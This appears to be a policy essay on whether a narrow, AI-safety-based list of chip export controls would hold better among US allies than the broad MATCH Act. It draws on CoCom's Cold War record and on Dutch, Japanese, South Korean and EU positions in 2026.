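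They extend the rules to everyone because they think a narrower agreement would not last. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

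How much a safety-based list of restrictions covers depends on which danger the government fears, so it is not always shorter. A government worried about engineered pathogens can allow most training and test the finished models for biological knowledge. But if it thinks a single training run could cause human extinction, it has to watch every large cluster in the world, including its own.

### The Mythos and Fable licences

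In June 2026 the United States briefly restricted two AI models because of what they could do. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that BIS ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 that Tuesday and took it offline on the Friday. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon's Andy Jassy had raised with the administration apparently triggered the order.

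The official reason, given by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Yet the licence requirement applied to every foreigner in the world and, as Cyber Security News pointed out, even to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees in the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called a worldwide requirement on such grounds "without precedent". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

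The order was too broad for its stated purpose because it covered Canadian programmers as well as Russian spies. It also fit a safety rationale poorly because it did not restrict Americans, and a criminal in Ohio can use a jailbreak as easily as one in Ontario. If the fault was serious enough to endanger people, the remedy was to make Anthropic fix it before anyone used the model.

About two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models. Kessler of BIS later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

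Officials restricted users in allied countries within a day, without publishing a standard for Anthropic to meet. But they tied the first relaxation to safeguards, and the episode lasted 18 days. A Chinese buyer of accelerators has no comparable way to regain access by making its models safer.

### What would make it a safety rule

The fifth question is whether a government applies its rule consistently, including at home. World trade law requires equal treatment only "where the same conditions prevail". The best safety reason for treating China differently is that conditions there differ, since American officials can inspect a laboratory in California but China often refuses to admit them.

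To rely on that reason, the United States would have to inspect its own laboratories. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation to require such evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Without a legal requirement, American laboratories would be inspected only when they agreed to it, and treating Chinese ones differently would be much harder to defend. The same reasoning would apply to a large data centre in any other country that refused inspection.

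If the controls are justified because a lead allows American companies to slow down, the government should also make sure that they do. Officials could specify what testing the extra months are for and report each year on whether it happened. If developers used the time only to train larger models, the lead would no longer justify the controls on safety grounds.

Chinese developers would also need a way to regain access. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat is useful only if the United States can also lift the restrictions. The United States would have little to offer under a law that later presidents could hardly loosen, and critics fear the MATCH Act would be such a law. Officials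 could instead publish the conditions for regaining access in advance: the same safeguards as a conduct-based listing, plus regular inspection of large clusters.

Jiang wants the controls removed before serious talks, and Amodei wants to keep them during the talks. Removing them in stages, as China met each condition, would partly satisfy both. The United States could first allow cloud rentals in supervised data centres, because that access is the easiest to withdraw. It could then allow sales of accelerators in counted batches, since they soon become outdated, and leave EUV machines until last, because they could keep working for decades after an agreement failed.

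## What Cold War export controls show about long and short lists

Lifting controls in stages would also require allied governments to keep the remaining ones, because many of the exports that matter most come from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Western governments faced a similar problem in the Cold War. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) decided which goods its members would withhold from communist countries. Its list was much longer in some years than in others, so CoCom is the best-documented test of whether allies stick to a short list better than a long one.

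### A committee without a treaty

CoCom had seven members when it began work on 1 January 1950 and eventually 17, including the United States, Japan and nearly all of NATO. It had no treaty. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the members had ever put their founding agreement in writing. Secrecy helped keep some members in, since their voters or laws might not have accepted the controls.

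CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which covered products with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. CoCom could not punish anyone, and each government licensed its own exporters and prosecuted violators under its own laws.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed product could ask for an exception, which every member had to approve. A government could override a refusal by citing its national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in 30 years. More often, governments avoided a refusal by keeping the case away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

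Because decisions had to be unanimous, a lenient government could keep a product off the common list, and a strict one could block an exception. In 1977 members rejected 31 of 1,087 requests for exceptions, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31.

### The China differential

During the Korean War, CoCom's members adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. A separate committee, ChinCom, administered the extra restrictions, which became known as the "China differential". ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the differential as a punishment for China's part in the war, whereas the controls on the Soviet Union were meant for a long rivalry. The differential remained in place after the fighting stopped in 1953.

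Britain and Japan wanted more trade with China and pressed for cuts. According to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*, even Britain's minimum proposal would have been a sweeping reduction. Britain had hinted that it would act alone if the United States refused, and although the report treated this as uncertain, Britain did so in 1957. Other members soon followed, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body. The United States kept its own stricter rules on China.

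In June of that year the CIA (1957) estimated that ending the differential could save about $35 million a year in prices and transport. Such savings suggest that China had been getting many of the goods anyway, by longer routes and at higher prices. It was hard to keep a product from China when a British company could legally sell it to the Soviet Union, China's ally.

Britain stayed in CoCom but dropped the additional controls on China, keeping the ones that applied to the whole communist bloc. This suggests that it objected to the extra restrictions and not to export controls in general. But the truce in Korea had also removed the original reason for them. The episode therefore supports two explanations: allies may abandon a list because it is too long, or because its purpose has expired.

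### The cuts of 1954 and 1958

CoCom never published its industrial list. Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated its length from national lists and private interviews, and the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their figures:

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| March 1958 | 181 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
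| August 1965 | 161 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The cuts of 1954 and 1958 each removed about 35 percent of the list. Item counts are a crude measure, because one item might be a single type of machine and another a whole class.

The allies were also becoming less dependent on the United States. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was 3.4 times as large as the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 the trade was larger. Bown (2023) notes that unanimity was easy at first because the allies needed American money. Even then, some officials in Washington wanted more pressure. In 1950 the US commerce secretary called for an "unequivocal effort" to secure European compliance, while the ambassador to Britain warned that trying to "dragoon" Europeans would cause resentment (UTS 2023).

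CoCom's members kept to the shorter list fairly well even as American aid declined, which suggests that money was not their only reason for cooperating. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on militarily significant goods and Washington generally deferred to its partners' wish for a narrow embargo.

A failed embargo from the same decade helps explain why. In 1962 the United States sought a NATO embargo to obstruct a Soviet oil pipeline. Britain and Italy refused to take part, and the embargo failed. *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations* suggests that they may have suspected the United States of protecting its oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. Both countries kept to CoCom's list while facing the same Soviet threat and dealing with the same American government. The main difference was that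 they doubted the pipeline embargo had a military purpose. This is only one case, but it suggests that the reason for a control matters at least as much as the number of controls.

Discipline weakened in the 1970s even though the list hardly changed in length. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. The United States, usually the strictest member, obtained 358 of the 836 exceptions approved in 1977. The Nixon administration had earlier let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. Lind and Mastanduno report that as the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too.

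### The 1982 pipeline sanctions

American officials also wanted to control a wider range of technology. In 1976 a Pentagon task force recommended focusing controls on manufacturing knowledge instead of finished products. Its report, known as the Bucy Report, argued that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled because using them improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. This resembles the argument that washing-machine chips should be restricted because the factory that makes them trains engineers.

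After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that affected a new Soviet pipeline, then extended them to European companies. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The British were also angry that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and honour their contracts, and the United States eventually gave way.

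### Milling machines for submarines

A narrow list with a clear military purpose could also fail. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines whose export CoCom's rules prohibited. A Leningrad shipyard used the technology to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. American intelligence analysts noticed the propellers in 1987.

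Hardly anyone in CoCom would have defended helping Soviet submarines hide, but Toshiba stopped turning down Soviet buyers when it learned that French companies were selling them similar equipment. The French government said those machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. A member that expected others to cheat therefore had less reason to lose a sale by obeying the rules.

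Technology leaked through spies as well as exporters. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 Soviet intelligence agents were trying to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. A shorter list would not have stopped the theft, but it would have given customs officers fewer products to watch.

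### The core list of 1990 and 1991

In June 1990, after most of Eastern Europe's communist governments had fallen, CoCom agreed to remove 30 of the industrial list's 116 categories and to replace the rest with a "core list". Earlier reviews had looked for changes to the existing list, but this time the members started from nothing and had to justify each item they included. In May 1991 they agreed on the new list, which removed about half of the remaining controls.

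CoCom later offered former adversaries a way out of its restrictions. *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a British government file, describes a forum for countries undergoing major reform. If those countries set up their own export controls, CoCom would relax its controls on them. Britain favoured small procedural concessions first and full removal later, depending on progress with export controls, democracy and arms agreements. The United States argued against admitting China and Vietnam, which it did not consider to be reforming.

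CoCom's 1991 core list is poor evidence that short lists last. The Soviet Union broke up that year and CoCom closed in March 1994, so members never had to keep to the list for long against a serious rival. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has a common list but lets each government decide what to export.

### Three explanations of why allies cooperate

Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992) distinguishes a strategic embargo, which restricts goods useful to an enemy's military, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken the enemy's whole economy. Mastanduno argues that CoCom was strongest when its members accepted the military reason for each control and the United States did not try to add other aims. For chips, this implies that allies are more likely to keep restricting EUV machines if they believe the stated danger is real and if Washington does not use the same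 list to protect American toolmakers. A short list would help because each item would be easier to defend, provided the items were not chosen arbitrarily.

Lisa Martin puts more weight on the costs to the country leading the cooperation. In *Coercive Cooperation* (Martin, 1992), she studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, including technology controls on the Soviet Union. She found that the leading country's commitment was most credible when that country accepted heavy costs itself and worked through international institutions. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* adds that a leader wins support with threats or side payments, because other countries would rather leave the sacrifice to the leader.

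On that account, a short list could fail if allied companies bore most of the cost. Most of the cost of a list confined to EUV machines and HBM, for example, would fall on Dutch and South Korean companies. Washington would be more convincing if it also gave up large accelerator sales, but it approved the H200 for China. A long list might work if the United States compensated its allies or made a believable threat. The MATCH Act relies on a threat, as the sanctions of 1982 did.

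Drezner (2000) argues that sanctions coalitions usually fail after governments have agreed to them, because companies break the rules for profit (sanctions busting) or governments stop enforcing them (backsliding). He found that cooperation was more likely to last when an international organisation supported it. If the same holds for chips, a narrower agreement would be easier to sign but no more likely to last unless an institution helped enforce it.

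Toshiba's sales fit Drezner's account of how sanctions fail, but they took place under an international organisation, CoCom. It had regular meetings and common rules but left enforcement to its members. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) points out that Drezner's original theory gave policymakers little guidance on which kinds of organisation help most.

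Drezner's remedy also conflicts with Lind and Mastanduno's advice. They oppose a new CoCom because a formal body would force countries that trade heavily with China to choose sides publicly, and some might refuse to join. In 1979 officials in several countries gave the Office of Technology Assessment a similar warning about making CoCom more formal. A limited body that compared licences and shipment records might avoid part of this problem, since it could help with enforcement without creating a public alliance against China.

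The three explanations are compatible on most points, and CoCom's history does not clearly favor any one of them. The failed pipeline embargo of 1962 best fits Mastanduno's explanation, the anger over American wheat sales fits Martin's, and the milling machines fit Drezner's. None of the three explanations implies that a government can keep its allies' cooperation simply by shortening the list.

### How far the comparison holds

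CoCom's members belonged to NATO or had a defence treaty with the United States, and crises in Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger of war with the Soviet Union. Chip-supplying countries today have different views of China. Japan has a territorial dispute with it, South Korea fears its retaliation, and the Netherlands faces no direct Chinese military threat. A common fear of AI catastrophe could in principle replace a common enemy, but allied governments have mostly given other reasons for their controls.

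Allies are also harder to persuade now because they trade more with China than they did with the Soviet bloc. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding minerals that their factories need. Heritage Foundation's *Export Controls and the Hard Case of China* makes the same contrast, describing the Soviet controls as cheap for the United States and its allies. This strengthens the case for a short list, since each product added to the list now costs an ally more than it did in the Cold War.

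Leaks would also do more damage than they did in the Cold War, because Chinese companies have been much better at copying and improving the technology they obtain than Soviet factories, which struggled to do so. A Chinese toolmaker could learn more from a few smuggled stacking tools than its Soviet counterpart would have learned from a similar purchase.

Concentrated supply makes some controls easier to maintain today than they were under CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno consider advanced technology concentrated among American allies in both periods, but CoCom also had to worry about Sweden and Switzerland, which were not members. The products with the strongest safety case for restriction now have far fewer sellers. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, so it cannot lose a sale to a competitor that ignores the rules, which was Toshiba's fear. Etching machines are more like the milling machines of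 the 1980s, because American and Japanese companies both make them and each can point to the other's sales to justify its own.

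## Whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would stay in

The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, yet its government spent the autumn of 2026 trying to stop the MATCH Act. This shows that an ally can accept a short list of controls and still oppose a long one. Nobody has yet asked an ally to sign a list justified only by catastrophic AI risk, so the case that allies would keep to one relies on what they have done under other rationales.

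### Three ways a coalition can become hollow

A member can leave by repealing its licence requirements or announcing that it no longer applies them to China. This is the easiest failure to detect, because governments publish their export regulations and toolmakers report their sales.

A member can also leave its published rules unchanged and approve nearly every licence application. To detect this, outsiders would need to know how many licences officials had granted, for which machines and to which factories. Revenue figures are a poor substitute. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+. The Netherlands began licensing the newer immersion machines before that period, so officials may have approved many sales. But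 the total probably includes dry machines, which need no licence, and older immersion machines shipped before the Dutch government extended its controls to them.

Finally, every member can comply with a list that is too short to restrain Chinese chip production. A sign of this would be that China's output of accelerators grew quickly even though none of the listed items reached it. A list containing only EUV machines would come close to failing this way. The EUV ban appears to have held completely for seven years, yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is still on course to make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026.

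### The Netherlands

IO+ reports that the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019. In 2023, the government began requiring export licences for the newer immersion machines.

In October 2023 the United States began restricting ASML's sales of the older 1970i and 1980i machines without waiting for the Dutch, on the ground that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for national sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licences in both countries. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing and copied the American wording on lithography into its own rules, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters. Reinette Klever, then the trade minister, said she had made the decision for Dutch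 security, because technological developments had made these exports riskier. That week ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said Chinese companies could use DUV machines to make 5 nm chips and potentially 3 nm ones, though not economically.

The Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection tools to its export controls from 1 April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* describes that step, too, as a way for ASML to apply for licences from The Hague instead of Washington.

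The Dutch government has refused to accept the MATCH Act. In May 2026 it said it preferred to assess licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). On 23 June Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, met the American commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington. He said afterwards that he wanted to keep sensitive technology from places where it could harm Dutch security. But he said this "must happen on a voluntary basis", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*.

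The Dutch government had formally rejected the bill by 18 November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners", in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). A week later Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, visited Beijing and told reporters there that the Dutch aimed to stop the bill from passing, according to Zhang. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and that the matter was of national interest, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act*.

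None of these statements includes a threat to lift existing Dutch controls, though Berendsen's choice of Beijing for his remarks may worry Washington. On 30 November Sjoerdsma told Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, that their countries' cooperation on export controls was world-class and that they should not put it at risk, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Sjoerdsma voelt steun vanuit Brussel voor verzet Match Act*. The Dutch record therefore gives little reason to expect the Netherlands to leave, but it is much weaker evidence of how strictly Dutch officials would apply a list that Washington had forced on them.

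### Japan

Japan's export controls of July 2023 apply to every destination, and the government refused to name China as the target. How strictly Japan restricts exports to China therefore depends on its decisions on individual licences, so officials can tighten or relax the policy without changing the regulation.

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses, after Japanese remarks about Taiwan. Japan's foreign ministry protested the same day, saying the ban targeted only Japan and departed from international practice, according to The Japan News' *Japan Urges China to Revoke Dual-Use Goods Export Ban* (2026). If Japan joined a safety rule that named only China, it would be defending the kind of measure it had just condemned. It could more easily join a rule that applied to any country refusing inspection.

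The two countries had another dispute in September, when Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of a chemical used to make chips, as ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (2026) reported. Japanese officials could see such disputes as a reason to avoid new chip controls, since China has shown that it can hurt Japanese industry. But they could also conclude that restraint on chips may not protect Japan much, because China imposed the January ban over Taiwan.

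Japan's government has said little in public about the MATCH Act compared with the Dutch government. This may be because Japan agrees with the bill's aims, or because it prefers to negotiate quietly while the Netherlands takes the blame.

### South Korea

South Korea makes few of the machines that the MATCH Act covers, but it has more at stake as a buyer because Samsung and SK Hynix need them for their memory factories in China. Since late 2025 the United States has approved shipments to these factories a year at a time instead of under a standing permission, the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in April 2026. The companies may bring in certain American equipment to keep the factories running but not to expand or upgrade them.

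The draft MATCH Act exempts equipment exports to existing foreign-owned factories. But the clause mentions only "exports", so it may not cover repairs, calibration or software updates (Nam 2026, *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*). A factory that could buy a new machine but not have it repaired would gain little from the exemption.

SK Hynix has already run into a conflict between two American policies. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, reports that the company was considering a $45 billion investment in New York and planned to pay for part of it by making more NAND storage memory at its factory in Dalian, China. The Commerce Department was reluctant to let the company install the American equipment it needed there, fearing that the factory would gain capacity or better technology. China's Global Times then urged South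 Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

Under a safety rationale, SK Hynix would win that dispute, since NAND has the weakest link to frontier AI of the three main kinds of memory. The company could also modernise its DRAM factory in Wuxi, provided it made no HBM there. American officials could put that condition in the yearly approvals.

The South Korean government has avoided taking a clear side. On 28 April 2026 the trade ministry held its first formal dialogue on export controls with ten companies and industry associations. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, senior official Yang Ki-wook said the government would put the national interest first and help chipmakers keep a commanding lead. An official could cite those aims for or against the MATCH Act, which would burden South Korean chipmakers' factories in China but also slow their Chinese rivals. *삼성·SK,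 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026), a report for the South Korean outlet Newsway, describes both effects.

South Korea has acted more decisively to keep its own technology from China. Since 13 September 2026, its courts have been able to impose prison sentences of up to 30 years for leaking sensitive technology to any foreign country. The Straits Times' *South Korea ramps up spy law to protect chip secrets from China* reports that half of the leaks abroad that police detected in 2025 involved China, and that prosecutors have indicted ten former Samsung employees for allegedly passing technology to CXMT. South Korea wants to protect its exports rather than prevent an AI catastrophe, but the skills it most wants to guard include those for making advanced memory, which a safety list would also protect.

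### Germany and the European Commission

The Dutch have turned their complaint into an EU one. On 30 November EU trade ministers discussed the bill with Greer. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", as quoted in The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. He also said the EU and the US both wanted to prevent the misuse of technologies that threatened their security.

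Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at the meeting, according to Fakti.bg's *EU opposes US over chip exports*. Germany has a commercial interest because its companies Zeiss and Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers. Poland's deputy minister, Michał Baranowski, was more conciliatory and asked both sides to cooperate on China instead of threatening each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. By 3 December, French President Emmanuel Macron had called the American approach coercion, UA.News reported, citing the German news programme Tagesschau.

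It is unclear what the EU would do if the bill passed. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said there would be a response if the law affected European companies, but that the EU would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering it. Sjoerdsma said ministers had discussed possible measures, but he declined to name any. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

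### What Chinese sales are worth

Published figures for ASML's dependence on China differ partly because some count only machine sales, while others count all sales, including servicing. China's share of sales also changes quickly from quarter to quarter.

| Period | What the figure counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All net sales | 29.1% | Zhang |
| 2025 | Described as revenue, but probably machines only | 33% | IO+ |
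| Last quarter of 2025 | Machine sales | 36% | The Straits Times |
| First quarter of 2026 | Machine sales | 19% | The Straits Times |
| January to September 2026 | Revenue | 19% | Hindustan Times |
| 2026, expected | All net sales | About 20% | Zhang |

Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML's 19 percent, according to the Hindustan Times. Its position is also weaker in that it competes with American companies and with Chinese toolmakers that are close to the level needed for advanced chips, while ASML's customers have no equal alternative. Any sales Tokyo Electron gives up may therefore go to a rival permanently.

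Estimates of what a servicing ban would cost ASML vary widely. IO+ gives $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year as the usual figure for service revenue, and up to $9 billion for all the Chinese sales at risk. Its November article reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put the effect of a full servicing ban at 14 to 15 percent of revenue and 16 to 17 percent of operating income. On ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, 14 to 15 percent is €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion, more than three times the usual estimate. The two figures can't both describe servicing alone. Dassen's may include lost sales of new machines, which would make it closer to the cost of the whole bill.

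A safety list would cost much less. Suppose ASML stopped servicing only the machines that make advanced chips, and every machine in China brought in the same service revenue. SMIC's advanced lines were estimated to need 16 machines. If that many of the 340 machines were affected, ASML would lose about $50 million to $70 million a year. If one in five were affected, it would lose $200 million to $300 million, still less than 1 percent of its revenue. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so continuing to withhold them would cost it no existing business, though it would forgo sales that might be large.

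These figures leave out retaliation. Under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company risks severe penalties if it abandons a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. Withdrawing engineers from a single SMIC factory could trigger those penalties.

### What the allies object to

A safety rationale would answer the complaint about cost better than the other complaints, at least for the Netherlands and South Korea. ASML could keep selling older immersion machines to factories making car chips, and the Korean companies could modernise their Chinese plants. Japan would benefit less. The list of restrictions would be shorter overall, but the safety case extends to machines that etch through-silicon vias for HBM, so Japan would have to restrict Tokyo Electron's versions, which are not yet restricted.

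Another complaint is that the United States is inconsistent. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, says Washington wants to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense," he said, according to Freedom Bunker.

Groothuis is right if the aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe. A developer can train a model on an H200 as soon as it arrives, but a new immersion machine adds only slightly to China's compute, and only after years of work. The US government could reply that machines last for decades while chips become outdated, which would explain a stricter rule for machines but not a generous one for chips.

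A fixed limit on American accelerator sales to China that permanently ended sales of H200s would answer the Dutch complaint that Europe loses revenue under a policy from which America exempts itself. Nvidia's decision to stop shipping licensed H200s doesn't answer it, because American policy still allowed the sales. Those sales were worth $2.4 billion in their last reported quarter, more than ASML usually earns in a year from servicing machines in China.

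The allies also disagree with Washington about the threat. Freedom Bunker quotes an analysis by the Center for European Policy Analysis, which argues that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that the United States appears accommodating towards Russia. A safety rationale would avoid part of this disagreement, because a Dutch minister can worry about an engineered pathogen or an AI system spreading through European networks without regarding China as an enemy. But the minister would still have to believe that such dangers are likely enough to justify restricting ASML, and governments might disagree about that as they now do about China.

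Sovereignty is the objection that a safety rationale would not address. The Dutch object to the United States deciding for them, and would object even if the American reason were excellent. Their agreement would remove the objection, whatever the reason for the restriction. The Dutch government resented the American restriction on ASML's 1980i lithography machines, but accepted much the same restriction once its own officials issued the licences.

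### No allied government has given a safety reason

No Dutch, Japanese, South Korean or EU official appears to have cited catastrophic AI risk as a reason for chip controls. Šefčovič's reference to the misuse of advanced technology could include AI-assisted attacks, but he did not say so. Klever spoke of security risks without mentioning AI models. The South Korean trade ministry has discussed controls in terms of military use and competitiveness.

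There doesn't seem to be an organised campaign to use ASML as a lever for AI safety either. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group quoted by IO+, calls DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain", but it is concerned with China's progress. Some Dutch critics call ASML Europe's strongest geopolitical lever and want the government to use it to resist American pressure. Researchers have proposed restricting EUV machines as part of an international halt to dangerous AI, but no government has adopted that plan.

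The lack of such statements weakens the prediction that allies would keep to a short list because they share its purpose. They might come to share it, and a serious accident could persuade them quickly. Europeans might also more readily accept that AI in general is a danger than that China is. A first sign would be a Dutch or Japanese regulation whose explanatory note mentioned engineered pathogens or loss of control over AI, or a licence refusal based on what a buyer intended to train.

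### Would a short list hold?

The EUV ban is the best evidence that the Netherlands would stay in. It has lasted since 2019 under at least three Dutch trade ministers, none of whom proposed lifting it even at the height of the quarrel over the MATCH Act. But it differs from other controls in that ASML had no Chinese EUV customers to lose. Ending service at a working factory means withdrawing staff and giving up some of the company's current income.

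One prediction is that a short list would not last because Washington would lose interest in it. A list that allowed most allied sales would satisfy neither the military nor the commercial aims of the MATCH Act's sponsors. Congress could keep a longer list of American controls for military reasons, as the United States did after Britain dropped the China differential in 1957. But Tokyo Electron would then win orders that Applied Materials and Lam Research had to refuse, and the two American companies would press Washington to relax its own rules or coerce Japan again. EUV machines don't create this problem, because no American company makes them.

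The allies might also treat the narrower reason as permission to sell everything it doesn't cover. Something similar happened after the Netherlands blocked EUV sales. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, and CXMT and YMTC have since stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

Under a safety rationale, however, most of those sales would be acceptable. A carmaker's chip supplier, for example, should be able to buy a 1980i. The dangerous sales are those near the edge of the list, such as an immersion machine for a mature factory next door to an advanced one, or an etching tool that the seller describes as general-purpose but the buyer wants for HBM. Dutch officials already favour judging applications case by case, which suits a list of this kind, but its success would depend on officials refusing suspicious applications.

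Allies could also treat the safety list as a minimum and keep other controls for other reasons. Klever's decision on the 1980i rested on Dutch security, and a safety agreement would not oblige her successor to reverse it.

The EUV ban would probably survive under any of these predictions. Limits on HBM sales would probably hold too, since Samsung and SK Hynix have more demand than they can meet and no wish to help their Chinese rivals, although smuggling through distributors would remain a problem. Restrictions on stacking tools and servicing are more doubtful, because they would require Tokyo Electron and ASML to give up current business for a reason that neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government has endorsed. An ally is therefore more likely to apply the restrictions incompletely than to withdraw. Japan might leave stacking tools off its list, or Dutch and Japanese officials might approve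 service contracts for factories they have reason to suspect.

### Coercion regardless of reasons

Supporters of the MATCH Act can reply that allied governments don't need to agree with the reason for the restrictions, because the foreign direct product rule applies to their companies regardless. ASML expects to earn about 80 percent of its 2026 revenue outside China, and its machines depend on light sources from its American subsidiary Cymer. If it had to choose, ASML would almost certainly give up the Chinese market to keep its access to American technology.

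American coercion has usually worked in the chip industry. TSMC stopped making Huawei's processors after the United States extended its foreign direct product rule in 2020. American restrictions on ASML's 1970i and 1980i lithography machines held for almost a year without Dutch agreement, and then the Dutch government adopted them. European governments defied the American pipeline sanctions of 1982, but their companies depended less on American technology than ASML does.

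The threat works only if allies expect Washington to carry it out. Greer told the Europeans that the MATCH Act was an initiative of Congress, according to UA.News, and Sjoerdsma has said the administration can choose not to implement it. The administration also approved the H200 sales and suspended the rule on subsidiaries in exchange for rare earths. Allied governments have some reason to think it would trade away a threat against ASML too.

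American officials also need help they can't easily compel. A rule that separates car-chip factories from advanced ones depends on knowing what each factory makes. China often refuses to admit American inspectors, but it lets in ASML's engineers, who can see how much a machine runs and what it prints. A Dutch government that had willingly agreed to the rule could ask ASML for that information and act on it. If it had adopted the rule under threat, it could copy the American list into Dutch law, collect little evidence and approve any licence application that looked plausible on paper. American officials would find this hard to prove, and punishing an ally for individual licence decisions would be harder than punishing it for having no rule.

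Coercion works better for simple bans than for conditional ones. Officials can tell without Dutch help whether ASML has shipped an EUV machine to China, but not whether a 1980i immersion machine in Shanghai is printing chips for cars or for accelerators. A government that relies on threats therefore has reason to ban every immersion machine, because it lacks the cooperation needed to license them factory by factory. This broader ban provokes most of the allied resistance.

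Washington could limit the threat to products where the safety case for restriction is strong and negotiate over the rest. This would add nothing to the restrictions the Dutch already place on EUV machines. Japan, however, would have to accept a new restriction on Tokyo Electron's stacking tools, and an offer to limit American accelerator sales would give it a better reason to agree than a deadline would.
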